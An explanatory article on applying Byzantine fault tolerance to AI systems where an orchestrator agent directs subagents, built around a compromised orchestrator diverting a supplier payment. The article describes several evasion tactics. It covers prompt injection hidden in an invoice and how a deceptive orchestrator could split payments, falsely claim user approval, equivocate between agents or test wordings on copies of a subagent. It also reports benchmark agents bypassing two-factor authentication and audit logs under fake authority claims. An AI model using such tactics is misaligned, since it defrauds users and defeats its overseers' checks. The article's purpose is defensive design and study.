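# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Compromised Coordinators in Multi-Agent AI Systems

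## Byzantine faults and AI pipelines with a coordinating agent

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep working correctly while some of them behave arbitrarily, for example by sending false messages, falling silent, or sending conflicting messages to different members. Computer scientists have studied it since 1980, and the main results are theorems about how many faulty machines a group can tolerate and under what conditions.

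Byzantine fault tolerance has a new application in AI products where one language model instructs others. The user gives a task to an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits up the task, instructs other agents, called subagents, and assembles their results. If the orchestrator goes wrong, its subagents are roughly in the position of officers whose general may be a traitor and who have nobody above him to ask. How many of the field's theorems from the past forty years apply here depends on their exact definitions, although the situations are similar enough that the theorems look ready to use.

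### Crashes, Byzantine faults and two ways to fail

When a node (any one computer in the group) crashes, it stops sending messages, but everything it sent before the crash was correct. A node with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including colluding with other faulty nodes or behaving perfectly for a month before it misbehaves. A crash is therefore the mildest Byzantine fault. Designers can believe every message that arrives if they expect only crashes, but not if they expect Byzantine faults.

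Byzantine faults include both accidents, such as a memory chip flipping a bit, and attacks by an intruder. The designer assumes that a faulty node may fail in any way and works out what the remaining nodes can still guarantee, rather than defending against each kind of failure separately. Tolerating arbitrary faults takes more machines and more messages than tolerating only crashes.

The guarantees cover safety, which means that the system never decides anything wrong, and liveness, which means that it eventually decides something. ("Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety".) Either is easy to guarantee alone. A payments program could guarantee safety by never paying anyone, or liveness by instantly paying everyone who asks. A safety failure happens at a definite moment, such as when the money leaves the account, but a liveness failure does not, because a system that has been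 silent for an hour might still answer in the next minute.

### The Byzantine Generals Problem

The term "Byzantine fault" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described a problem about faulty computers as a story about generals at war. NASA and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command funded part of the work. The three had already published the problem in 1980, and Lamport later said that the main reason for the second paper was to give it a better name. He had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers problem received because it was told as a story about philosophers at a dinner table. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might be offended.

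In the story, several divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm exactly, while traitors can do anything they like.

Lamport and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would make all loyal generals decide on the same plan and prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They declined to formalise the second goal, since that would require defining a bad plan precisely. They looked instead at how the generals reach a decision. Each general reports what he has observed, and all of them apply the same rule, such as a majority vote, to the same set of reports. A few traitors can then swing a vote between attack and retreat only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split,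 in which case neither choice was bad.

This works only if every loyal general has the same set of reports, and a traitor can send different reports to different people. So the problem shrinks to a single general getting a single value across to the rest. In that form a commanding general must send an order to his n − 1 lieutenants (n being the total number of generals) such that two "interactive consistency" conditions hold:

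- IC1: The loyal lieutenants all carry out one and the same order.
- IC2: When the commander himself is loyal, the order they carry out is the one he sent.

In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", condition IC1 requires all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order, and IC2 requires them to obey the commander's order if he is loyal. IC1 therefore follows from IC2 when the commander is loyal, and only IC1 applies when he is a traitor. A traitorous commander may send no order at all, in which case the lieutenants default to "retreat". The paper's best-known result is that three generals cannot guarantee both conditions if one of them is a traitor and their messages are unsigned.

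Neither condition requires the order to be good. If a traitorous commander orders every lieutenant to march into a swamp and they all obey, the algorithm has still met both conditions. IC1 holds because the lieutenants all obeyed the same order, and IC2 holds because it applies only to loyal commanders.

This was deliberate, because in the full problem every general takes a turn as commander and sends out his own observation, and combining all those observations at the end protects against bad plans. When one commander's order is the only input, there is nothing to combine. A pipeline with a single orchestrator is, by default, this reduced case. So is leader-based replication, where a group of servers follows one server's proposals, and designers there have had to add a separate check on what the leader proposes.

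### Orchestrators and subagents in practice

Coding tools now commonly use this arrangement. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, hands off some of its work to subagents, which are other "Claudes" working in parallel on parts of the task. OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding agent, Codex, on March 16, 2026. *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026) describes them as very similar to Anthropic's.

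OpenAI's developer guide to its multi-agent mode describes a root agent that starts subagents, gives each a task, sends them further messages, waits for results and writes the final answer. Subagents can start their own subagents, with no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents, but by default at most three subagents run at once. Each subagent has an address, such as `/root/reviewer/tester`, and each message carries a label with the sender's name. When a subagent finishes, its answer goes straight to its parent.

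The root agent chooses how much of the conversation to pass on to each subagent it starts. OpenAI lists the subagent's narrow view as a benefit, since a bounded task with its own context keeps unrelated work from interfering, and for most purposes it surely is one. But a subagent may then never see what the user asked for, and the root agent, whose orders the subagent would need to check, decides whether it does.

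The design is less restrictive about communication between subagents. They can message other running agents and list the whole tree, including the last task message each agent received. They could therefore compare orders if someone told them to. But all the agents run on the same underlying model with the same tools, so whatever fools one may well fool the rest.

OpenAI automatically gives every subagent a set of instructions that developers cannot edit or remove. These instructions tell the subagent that it belongs to a team, that all its agents are equally intelligent and capable, and how to exchange messages with the others. They do not address the case where a parent agent's orders look wrong.

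### The invoice example

One example will serve from here on. A user asks an orchestrator to settle the month's supplier invoices. The orchestrator has three subagents:

- A reads the invoices and reports what the user owes to whom.
- B checks the supplier records, including the bank account on file for each supplier.
- C issues payments, and is the only agent with the tools to do so.

The user talks only to the orchestrator. A, B and C work properly, but the orchestrator is compromised and is steering the job toward a payment of 40,000 to account X, whose owner is owed nothing.

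If the orchestrator had crashed after hearing from A, no supplier would have been paid. That would be a liveness failure, which the user could fix by starting again. Instead, C receives a well-formed order to pay 40,000 to account X, with a note that the invoice and the supplier record are both in order. If C complies, that is a safety failure, and starting again will not recover the money.

The orchestrator can divert the payment in two ways. It can tell B that the payment is going to the supplier's usual account while telling C to pay X. This is equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to recipients who should all have received the same one. Or it can tell all three subagents that X is the supplier's new account. This is a consistent lie, as in the swamp example. Every subagent acts on the same instruction, so IC1 is satisfied, but the money is still lost.

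The example also differs from the Byzantine generals problem. Lieutenants are all supposed to receive the same order, but subagents divide the work, so A's order to read and C's order to pay *should* differ. IC1 can apply only to the facts that several orders share, here the payee, the account and the amount. Someone therefore has to specify which parts of the orders should match before any classical algorithm is useful. This is easy for a payment but seems much harder for "look into these five competitors".

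### How an orchestrator goes wrong

An orchestrator can give the same order without an intruder taking control of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes three broad categories of risk. A model may pursue the wrong objective because it is misaligned, has misunderstood the task or has been misled by a third party, for example through instructions hidden in a website. It may understand the task but make mistakes in carrying it out. Or it may cause harm by faithfully following a harmful instruction. The last category falls outside the present subject, because an orchestrator that pays account X on a dishonest user's instructions is still loyal to that user.

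The other two categories have several versions in the invoice example.

Injected text is the version of this fault that gets the most attention. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line, perhaps in white type on a white page, saying that payments must now go to account X. Agent A copies the line into its report, as it should, and the orchestrator treats it as an instruction. Developers test for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 records better robustness to such injections than the previous Sonnet had, but this improvement still falls some way short of immunity.

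A faulty tool does the same damage with no attacker in the conversation when, for example, a lookup service returns the wrong account and the orchestrator accepts it. The model itself may also be at fault. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, acknowledges that imperfect training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of it. The orchestrator can also make plain mistakes, such as misreading 4,000 as 40,000 or taking the account number from the wrong row of a table.

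C can receive the same message in all of these cases, which is the best argument for borrowing the Byzantine model. C does not need to diagnose the orchestrator, because a defence that holds against arbitrary behaviour also holds against misread decimals. The counterargument is that such a defence adds overhead. Most bad orders in practice are probably mistakes, which do not adapt to checks as an attacker would, so defences with less overhead may catch a large share of them.

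A deeper difficulty is defining "loyal" for an orchestrator. A loyal general executes a known algorithm, so anyone with a copy of the algorithm and a record of the messages he received could work out whether he followed it. An orchestrator has to follow an instruction in English. If the user said "settle the invoices" and one of them is in dispute, it is unclear whether an orchestrator that pays it is faulty. The theorems assume that this question has an answer. It does in the account X example, which is partly why the example is useful, but for many real tasks it does not.

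### What developers tell subagents to assume

Askell and Carlsmith answer most directly how a subagent should regard its orchestrator. Their constitution separates Claude's "principals", whose instructions carry weight, from everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on Claude) and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. Whether an entity counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. So when a Claude model orchestrates Claude subagents, it acts as operator, user or both for each of them, and anything they send back is a conversational input.

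Authority therefore flows only downward. When the line of white type reaches the orchestrator in A's report, it counts only as information. But if the orchestrator makes one mistake and writes "pay 40,000 to account X" to C, C receives the same content as an instruction from a principal. The orchestrator was the one check that should have stopped it, and C cannot tell from the order where the account number came from.

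OpenAI ranks authority in a similar way, with system messages above developer messages, developer messages above user messages, and no authority for tool outputs or the model's own earlier messages. The application sets each message's role, and the model cannot. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include a clarification on false or unsupported premises, which is loosely related, but nothing on subagents.

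Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", in Askell and Carlsmith's words. It should generally follow even an odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, stated or not, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Their example is an airline that forbids its customer service assistant to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the rule is related to flight delays and follow it.

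This seems right as a default. A subagent that demanded reasons for every order would be useless, and the constitution emphasizes that overcaution does real harm. But the test is designed to catch instructions that look strange or harmful, and an instruction to pay a supplier looks routine.

C could also use the constitution's guidance on text in a user's message that claims to come from someone with higher authority. Claude should be wary of such text when it would unlock something, and can be less wary when it asks for more caution. For payments, C could accept "hold everything" on thin evidence and require much stronger evidence for "pay account X". Askell and Carlsmith also prefer raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed over anything more drastic, ideally before the work begins. Their reasons for a model not to act on its own suspicions also apply to C, which often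 has limited context, cannot always verify claims, and may be the target of deliberate deception.

They do provide for a compromised chain of command, in which the people giving orders lose their legitimacy. But their examples are stolen model weights and rogue insiders at Anthropic, and they offer no test that a subagent could apply to an orchestrator. They expect to publish more detailed guidance on multi-agent systems. In the meantime, C can ask its principal for clarification, but that principal is the orchestrator, which may itself be compromised.

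## What one subagent can detect on its own

One of the field's first theorems shows that a lieutenant who can ask a colleague about his orders still cannot work out whether his commander is a traitor. C is in a slightly worse position because it has no colleague to ask.

### Three generals, one traitor

A commander sends an order, either "attack" or "retreat", to two lieutenants. At most one of the three generals is a traitor. Messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant can misreport what the commander told him and nobody can prove otherwise. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack. He asks Lieutenant 2 what the commander told him, and Lieutenant 2 answers "retreat". Lamport and colleagues point out that this can happen in two ways:

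- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The commander ordered both of them to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying about it. The commander is loyal, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
- The commander is the traitor. He ordered Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 is reporting this honestly. Only IC1 applies, so the two lieutenants must do the same thing as each other.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, and his decision can depend only on what he has received. Since he has to attack if Lieutenant 2 is lying, he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So when the commander is the traitor, one lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, and IC1 fails.

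This argument is based on indistinguishability. A node that receives the same messages in two situations must act the same way in both, even if the right action differs. Roughgarden's *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (2021) explains that an honest node may be able to deduce that one of the other two is faulty but not which one, because either could be framing the other. Likewise, if subagent B tells subagent C that the supplier's account is not X, C learns that something is wrong, but B might be the compromised one.

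Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this argument, even though its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong. They cite the 1980 paper *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* for a rigorous proof. Before that paper, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

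The informal version is weak because the lieutenants exchange only one message each, and twenty rounds of questions might expose the traitor. A proof has to rule out every possible protocol, including ones nobody has thought of.

*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short way to do this, which Roughgarden works through in detail. Suppose some protocol works for three generals. Two copies of each general sit in a ring, in this order: a commander whose order is "attack", Lieutenant 1, a copy of Lieutenant 2, a second commander whose order is "retreat", a copy of Lieutenant 1, and finally Lieutenant 2, who sits next to the first commander. Each follows the protocol with his two neighbours, believing that the three of them are the whole army.

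The "attack" commander and Lieutenant 1 are neighbours, and they cannot distinguish the ring from an army of three whose other member is a traitor playing the parts of the remaining four generals. The protocol works in such an army and the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 attacks. By the same argument, the copy of Lieutenant 2 beside the "retreat" commander retreats. But Lieutenant 1 and the copy of Lieutenant 2 are also neighbours. To them, the ring is like an army with a traitorous commander, where IC1 requires them to do the same thing. Since one attacks and the other retreats, the protocol cannot exist.

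The traitor's method here works against any protocol without signatures, because he runs copies of the loyal generals and sends whatever they would have sent. Signatures defeat it because he cannot sign for the generals he is imitating.

### From three generals to 3f + 1

With unsigned messages, generals need to number at least 3f + 1 to reach agreement despite f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by having three generals simulate the generals of a larger army.

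No protocol can let six generals survive two traitors, because three generals could then use it to survive one traitor, which is impossible. Each of the three would play two of the six parts, with the commander playing the six-general commander and one lieutenant. A single traitor would corrupt only the two parts he plays, which the protocol can survive. All the parts played by loyal generals would therefore obey the same order, and each loyal general would do what his parts do. The argument works for any number of traitors f, because three players can always divide 3f or fewer parts so that none of them has more than f. It therefore takes at least four generals to survive one traitor, seven to survive two and ten to survive three.

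Requiring only rough agreement does not lower the bound, though it might seem easier, especially for language models, which seldom phrase anything the same way twice. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who sends a time of attack. The loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this, they could also agree exactly. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants would always agree, because their times would be at most ten minutes apart and so could not fall on opposite sides of the 40-minute gap.

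The invoice pipeline has four nodes (the orchestrator, A, B and C), the minimum needed to tolerate one traitor. But Lamport and colleagues' basic algorithm for four generals also assumes that each general can send messages directly to every other.

### When every message goes through the orchestrator

Lamport and colleagues also treat the generals as points in a network, with a line between any two who can exchange messages. If two loyal lieutenants can reach each other only through traitors, no algorithm can guarantee IC1. With unsigned messages and the minimum of 3f + 1 generals, their algorithm needs a line between every pair of generals. With signed messages, each loyal general only needs to be able to reach every other loyal general through loyal generals alone, which they show is the weakest condition under which the problem is solvable.

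Many AI pipelines do not meet even that condition. If the subagents communicate only through the orchestrator, in a hub-and-spoke network, then a compromised orchestrator sits on every path between them. Suppose B signs a statement giving the supplier's account as Y. The orchestrator cannot alter the statement without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold the statement. C could refuse to pay without a statement, which would protect the money. But someone would have to tell C in advance to expect one, and C still could not tell whether the orchestrator had withheld it or B had never written it. This rule would also sacrifice liveness for safety, because the orchestrator could stop every payment by withholding statements.

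Products differ in how many communication channels they give subagents. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code subagent normally starts with only a written prompt from the orchestrator, not the orchestrator's conversation, and returns only its final message. But according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, subagents can also message each other if the orchestrator named them when it started them. This is awkward, because whether subagents can share information about the orchestrator depends partly on whether the orchestrator named them.

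The same guide describes agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. Teammates message each other directly, and the user can talk to any of them without going through the lead agent. A direct channel to the user would help C more than one to B, because the user knows which payments they wanted.

Claude Code can also start a subagent as a "fork", which receives a copy of the conversation so far. If C were a fork, it could read the user's request directly, but it would also receive whatever text had misled the orchestrator.

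### An army of two

If C can communicate only with the commander, it is effectively the only lieutenant, and the impossibility theorem does not apply. Lamport and colleagues limit the theorem to three or more generals in a footnote, "since the problem is trivial for two generals". A single lieutenant satisfies IC2 by obeying the commander, and IC1 cannot fail because there is no other lieutenant to disagree with.

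When the commander is a traitor, a lone lieutenant satisfies both conditions whatever he does. IC2 does not apply, and IC1 is met because there is no other lieutenant to compare him with. Obedience is the solution only because he cannot tell a traitor from a loyal commander, and refusing a loyal one would break IC2. Neither condition accounts for the harm of obeying a traitor, so this solution should not be taken as advice for C.

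A designer who wants to prevent the loss of 40,000 therefore has to add a condition, such as "C pays only what the user asked for". C cannot guarantee this by itself either, since it may never have seen the user's request. The condition also conflicts with IC2 in practice, because almost any rule that makes C refuse bad orders will sometimes make it refuse good ones.

### Which lies leave a trace

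*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) identifies which faults the correct nodes can detect if they pool everything they know. It assumes that messages carry reliable proof of who sent them, but even then only two of its four classes of fault are detectable.

| Class of fault | What the correct nodes can establish | Invoice example | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Everything they see fits a run with no faults | The orchestrator tells C that X is the supplier's account | No |
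| Ambiguous | Someone is faulty, but perhaps not one of the suspects | The orchestrator names X and B names Y, with nothing to show who is wrong | No |
| Omission | A suspect did not send a message it should have sent | The orchestrator never answers a question it has to answer | Yes, though a late answer clears it |
| Commission | A suspect sent messages that no correct node would send | The orchestrator signs two accounts for one payment when its rules allow only one | Yes |

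In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's example, two nodes each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third node, which adds them and sends the total to a recipient. If the total is 23, the recipient can infer that at least one of the three nodes is faulty, but not which one or how many. If the total is 17, the recipient can't detect a fault, even if the true total was 7.

The user's conversation with the orchestrator is a private input that no other node can observe. If the orchestrator orders subagent C to pay account X, C cannot rule out that the user typed in that account, so it has no grounds to accuse the orchestrator.

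Their classes also depend on what a correct node is supposed to do. The more loosely an orchestrator's role is specified, the more behaviour fits some correct run and the less C can detect. A tighter specification lets C detect more. If the developer decides that orchestrators never supply account numbers, and that C always takes them from the supplier record, then an order containing an account number is a commission fault that C can detect alone. Such a rule is fairly easy to write for payments, but it is hard to imagine one for a research task.

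### Rules, readings and earlier orders

C can compare an order with its standing rules, with its own tool readings and with earlier orders.

Standing rules are useful only if they come from a source other than the orchestrator. In Claude Code, a developer can define C in advance, with its own system prompt and a limited set of tools. Suppose the prompt forbids any payment over 25,000 to an account that C has never paid before. The order for 40,000 breaks this rule. A compromised orchestrator, if careful, would split the order into two payments of 20,000. If the rule exempts payments the user has approved, the orchestrator would falsely state that the user had approved this one.

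C also has to act on the conflict, which language models do not always do. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents in multi-agent systems follow rules, claims of authority such as "CEO override" cut compliance by nearly 49% on average, more than any other kind of pressure. Agents bypassed two-factor authentication, skipped audit logs and exported sensitive data without encryption. Under this pressure, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B complied at most 36% of the time. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are old by now, and current ones may well comply more often.

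*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes a milder test, in which one agent asked another for something it should have refused, such as a dirty joke. Agents gave in more often when they had lower status. A dirty joke is much less serious than a stolen payment, but subagents also have lower status by design. It seems safer to build the limit into the payment tool, where no wording can bypass it.

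C's own tool readings are harder for the orchestrator to explain away. Only B reads the supplier records in the example, so the developer would have to give C access as well. If C then finds account Y on file, the order conflicts with a record the orchestrator did not write. Lamport and colleagues similarly recommend that computer systems take an important input from several devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. Getting every processor to use the same reading does not help if the reading is meaningless.

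The orchestrator can reply that the supplier changed banks yesterday and the record is out of date. Suppliers do change banks, so C cannot dismiss this. Honest sources can also disagree, as when two processors read a clock just as it advances and get different times. A lying orchestrator could avoid the dispute by inventing a new supplier with no history, or by getting another agent to change the record first. If a faulty lookup service misled the orchestrator, it will probably mislead C too.

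The most direct evidence against the orchestrator is an order that contradicts an earlier one. If it told C on Monday to use account Y and on Friday to use account X, both orders came from the orchestrator, so nobody could have framed it. But the second order may be a legitimate correction. C also has to remember Monday's order to notice the change. A Claude Code subagent keeps its history if the orchestrator or the developer resumes it, but a new one starts with none. A compromised orchestrator can therefore avoid the contradiction by starting a new C, or by naming account X from the beginning.

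### Can a language model judge the order itself?

One objection is that C receives a paragraph of English, while the generals received a single word, such as "attack", with nothing suspicious about it. Language models are good at noticing when a paragraph looks wrong. C might question a bill for 40,000 from a stationery supplier, or a note asking it to hurry and not mention the payment to anyone.

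This gives C more to go on than the lieutenants had, but the indistinguishability argument holds however clever the lieutenant is. If a loyal orchestrator and a lying one send C the same text, and everything else C can see is the same, C will respond to both in the same way. Because language models choose their words partly at random, this means that each possible response has the same probability in both cases. Roughgarden notes that randomness does not solve the generals' problem either.

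The rule for updating odds makes this more precise:

odds of a compromised orchestrator after the order = odds before × P(order | compromised) ÷ P(order | loyal)

If compromised and loyal orchestrators are equally likely to send a given order, receiving it should make C no more suspicious than before. A careful compromised orchestrator therefore tries to make its orders look ordinary, and can leave out the note about hurrying or add a plausible reason for the large bill. It still has to name account X, because that is where the money has to go. C's judgement therefore adds dependable evidence only where the order conflicts with something the orchestrator does not control, such as a developer's rule, a bank record or a fact C learned in training. For example, C may know that German account numbers in the international format begin with DE.

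A liar may have a further advantage if the whole pipeline runs on one model, because it can test different wordings on a copy of C until one works, much as the traitor in the ring of six runs copies of the loyal generals.

None of this applies to honest mistakes. Common sense will probably catch a fair number of them, but it will also raise false alarms. Suppose one payment order in a thousand is bad, and C flags half of the bad orders and 1% of the good ones. It would then hold up about twenty good payments for every bad one it stopped. That is reasonable if a person can clear each one in a minute, but a serious drawback if C can't reach that person.

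## Detecting a coordinator that gives different agents different orders

The compromised orchestrator in the invoice example has a good reason to equivocate. B would probably object to account X, because the supplier records name account Y. The orchestrator therefore asks B to verify Y while telling C to pay X. Each order looks normal by itself, and the conflict appears only if B and C compare the orders they received.

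An orchestrator can also give agents different orders by accident, since it writes each order separately and may copy an account number correctly into one and wrongly into another. Comparing the orders should catch most of these mistakes, because nobody is trying to hide them.

### Comparing unsigned orders

For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues give the algorithm OM(m) ("oral message"). It tolerates up to m traitors among at least 3m + 1 generals (m is their letter for f). It assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that a general can tell when a message is missing.

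In OM(0), which assumes no traitors, the commander sends his order to every lieutenant. Each lieutenant obeys the order he receives, or retreats if he receives none. For larger values of m, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant reports the order he received to all the other lieutenants. He does this by acting as the commander in a new run of OM(m − 1).
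3. Each lieutenant now has his own order from the commander and one report from every other lieutenant. He obeys the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

Step 2 repeats the algorithm on a smaller scale because a traitorous lieutenant can also send different reports to different lieutenants. If there is only one traitor, each report is a single message, but if there may be two, the lieutenants have to cross-check each report as they would an order.

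Suppose there are four generals and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The commander sends the order v to all three lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 that he received v, but Lieutenant 3 claims to have received x. Lieutenant 2 has v, v and x, so he obeys v. Lieutenant 1 also has two copies of v, whatever Lieutenant 3 tells him. Both loyal lieutenants obey the loyal commander, as IC2 requires.

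Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends x to Lieutenant 1, y to Lieutenant 2 and z to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants are all loyal and report their orders truthfully to one another, so each ends up with x, y and z. They apply the same rule to these orders and therefore do the same thing. If all three orders differ, they retreat. IC1 holds, and IC2 does not apply.

The lieutenants can agree on what to do without all learning who lied. If the commander sends each lieutenant a different order, they can all work out that he is the traitor, because otherwise both of the others would have to be lying. But if he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3, all three attack, and only Lieutenant 3 knows that the commander is the traitor, since both colleagues contradict the order he received. Lieutenant 1 has two copies of "attack" and one report of "retreat", which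 is what he would have if Lieutenant 3 were lying. Lieutenant 3 cannot convince him otherwise, because a traitor would make the same accusation.

The proof for larger groups follows the same two cases. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors, and there are at least 3m lieutenants. That is enough for OM(m − 1) to deliver every report consistently, so all loyal lieutenants have the same list and reach the same majority. If the commander is loyal, the loyal lieutenants outnumber the traitors, so their reports form the majority.

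This method needs many more messages as the number of traitors grows. Four generals guarding against one traitor send 9 messages (3 in the first round and 6 in the second). Seven generals guarding against two traitors send 6 + 30 + 120 = 156, and ten guarding against three send 3,609. The method always uses m + 1 rounds to guard against m traitors, and Fischer and Lynch proved that any algorithm that copes with m traitors may need that many. An AI pipeline can easily handle nine messages. Even 156 would be manageable if each contained only an account number and ordinary code processed it instead of a language model.

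The larger problem is that OM(1) makes the subagents agree on an account number but doesn't ensure that the number is correct. Suppose the developer has the orchestrator send the account number to A, B and C, who then run OM(1). The orchestrator sends X, the wrong number, to A and C, and sends Y to B. The majority is X, so all three subagents settle on X and C pays the wrong account, even though OM(1) worked as designed.

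C would do better to ignore the majority and hold the payment whenever it receives two different account numbers. But then a compromised B could block every payment by making up a different one. With unsigned messages, C has to choose between those two risks.

### Signed orders and proof of guilt

Signatures largely remove that choice. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message undetected, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors may still sign for one another. The algorithm for signed messages, SM(m), works as follows:

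1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. When a lieutenant receives a properly signed order that he has not seen before, he adds it to his set of orders. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, he adds his own signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant picks an order from his set by a fixed rule. If the set contains one order he obeys it, and if it is empty he retreats. If it contains several, any rule will do as long as everyone uses the same one.

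Three generals can survive one traitor if they sign their messages, but not otherwise. Suppose the commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. The lieutenants exchange these orders, so both have the set {attack, retreat} and make the same choice from it. They also know that the commander is the traitor, because only he could have signed both orders. Either lieutenant can prove this to anyone who can check the signatures.

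The repeated relaying in step 2 guards against a commander who holds back a second order and has an accomplice show it to one lieutenant at the last moment. If an order arrives with the signatures of m lieutenants, at least one of them is loyal, because a traitorous commander has at most m − 1 accomplices. That loyal lieutenant has already sent the order to everyone else.

For payments, the developer can make the rule "hold the payment if the set contains more than one account". B cannot trigger a hold by lying, because B cannot sign for the orchestrator.

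SM(m) works with any number of traitors, but it guarantees nothing useful to a lone loyal lieutenant. If the only participants are the orchestrator, B and C, and the first two are compromised, B can show C a signed order for account X that matches the one C received, so C finds no conflict and pays.

Step 3 also requires a lieutenant to know when no more messages can arrive. Lamport and colleagues calculate this from the longest time a message can take, μ, and the largest difference between two generals' clocks, τ. A lieutenant waits until k(μ + τ) after the start for an order with k signatures. An AI agent's response time has no such reliable limit, because the agent may answer in five seconds or spend an hour running tools.

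Replicated services, which run copies of the same program on several servers called replicas, have a similar problem because networks can delay messages unpredictably. They therefore generally need 3f + 1 replicas even when they sign their messages. Two conflicting signed orders still prove the coordinator's guilt whenever they turn up, but C has to decide how long to wait for them before paying.

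### Logs that preserve the evidence

Signed orders are useful as evidence only if somebody keeps them and brings them together. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a system that does this for any group of computers that sign their messages.

In one example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another before either returns any. Each client has received a valid reply, so they can discover the fault only by cooperating. The server might try to hide it by keeping a separate log for each client that shows correct behaviour.

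PeerReview prevents this with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same one. Every node logs the messages it sends and receives, and gives each log entry a hash that also depends on the entry before:

h(k) = H(h(k − 1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)))

H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and s, t and c are the entry's sequence number, type and content. Changing an old entry would therefore change every later hash.

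Each message includes the latest hash of the sender's log, signed by the sender. Recipients forward these signed hashes to the sender's witnesses, the other nodes responsible for checking it. The witnesses ask the sender for the part of its log that connects the hashes, which a node with a single log can always supply. If the sender keeps two conflicting logs, it cannot connect their hashes, and its own signatures prove that it is faulty.

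The witnesses also rerun the node's software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. They mark a node as "exposed" if they can prove a fault, and as "suspected" if it does not answer. Correct nodes never expose each other, so a false accusation cannot succeed. Complete detection requires every faulty node to have at least one correct witness, and its message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes. This limits the full version to a few hundred nodes, enough for most AI pipelines.

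Rerunning the software transfers badly to language models, because Haeberlen and colleagues assume that a correct node always produces the same output from the same input. A developer could log the model's replies as inputs and rerun only the surrounding program. This would show whether the program delivered the orders that the model wrote, but not whether the model should have written them. The check for conflicting logs does not require repeatable output, because it needs only hashes and signatures.

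PeerReview also detects faults only after they have affected a correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that this is not enough when the damage is permanent, such as when a cash machine dispenses money. C's payment is similar. The user could use a log to find out what happened and perhaps prevent next month's diversion, but C needs a safeguard that works before it pays.

### Counters that prevent equivocation

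*PeerReview* detects equivocation after it happens, but a small trusted component can prevent it. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed giving each machine a log that it can add to but cannot edit, even if the rest of the machine is compromised. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, reduced the trusted component to little more than a counter and a cryptographic key.

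In their scheme, a sender called Mallory must attach a certificate from her trusted counter to every message. She gives the counter a hash of the message and a new, higher number. The counter moves up to that number and can never move back down. It returns a certificate that ties the message to the number and states the counter's previous value.

If Mallory ties "the account is Y" to number 7 and sends it to Bob, she cannot also tie "the account is X" to number 7 for Alice. She can tie it to number 8, but the certificate shows that the counter moved from 7 to 8. Alice then knows that a message with number 7 exists and can refuse to act until she has seen it, without her and Bob having to talk to each other.

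If an orchestrator numbers all its orders on one counter, C will see gaps all the time, because most orders are for other agents. The developer should reserve one counter for statements that every subagent must receive, so that a gap always means a statement is missing.

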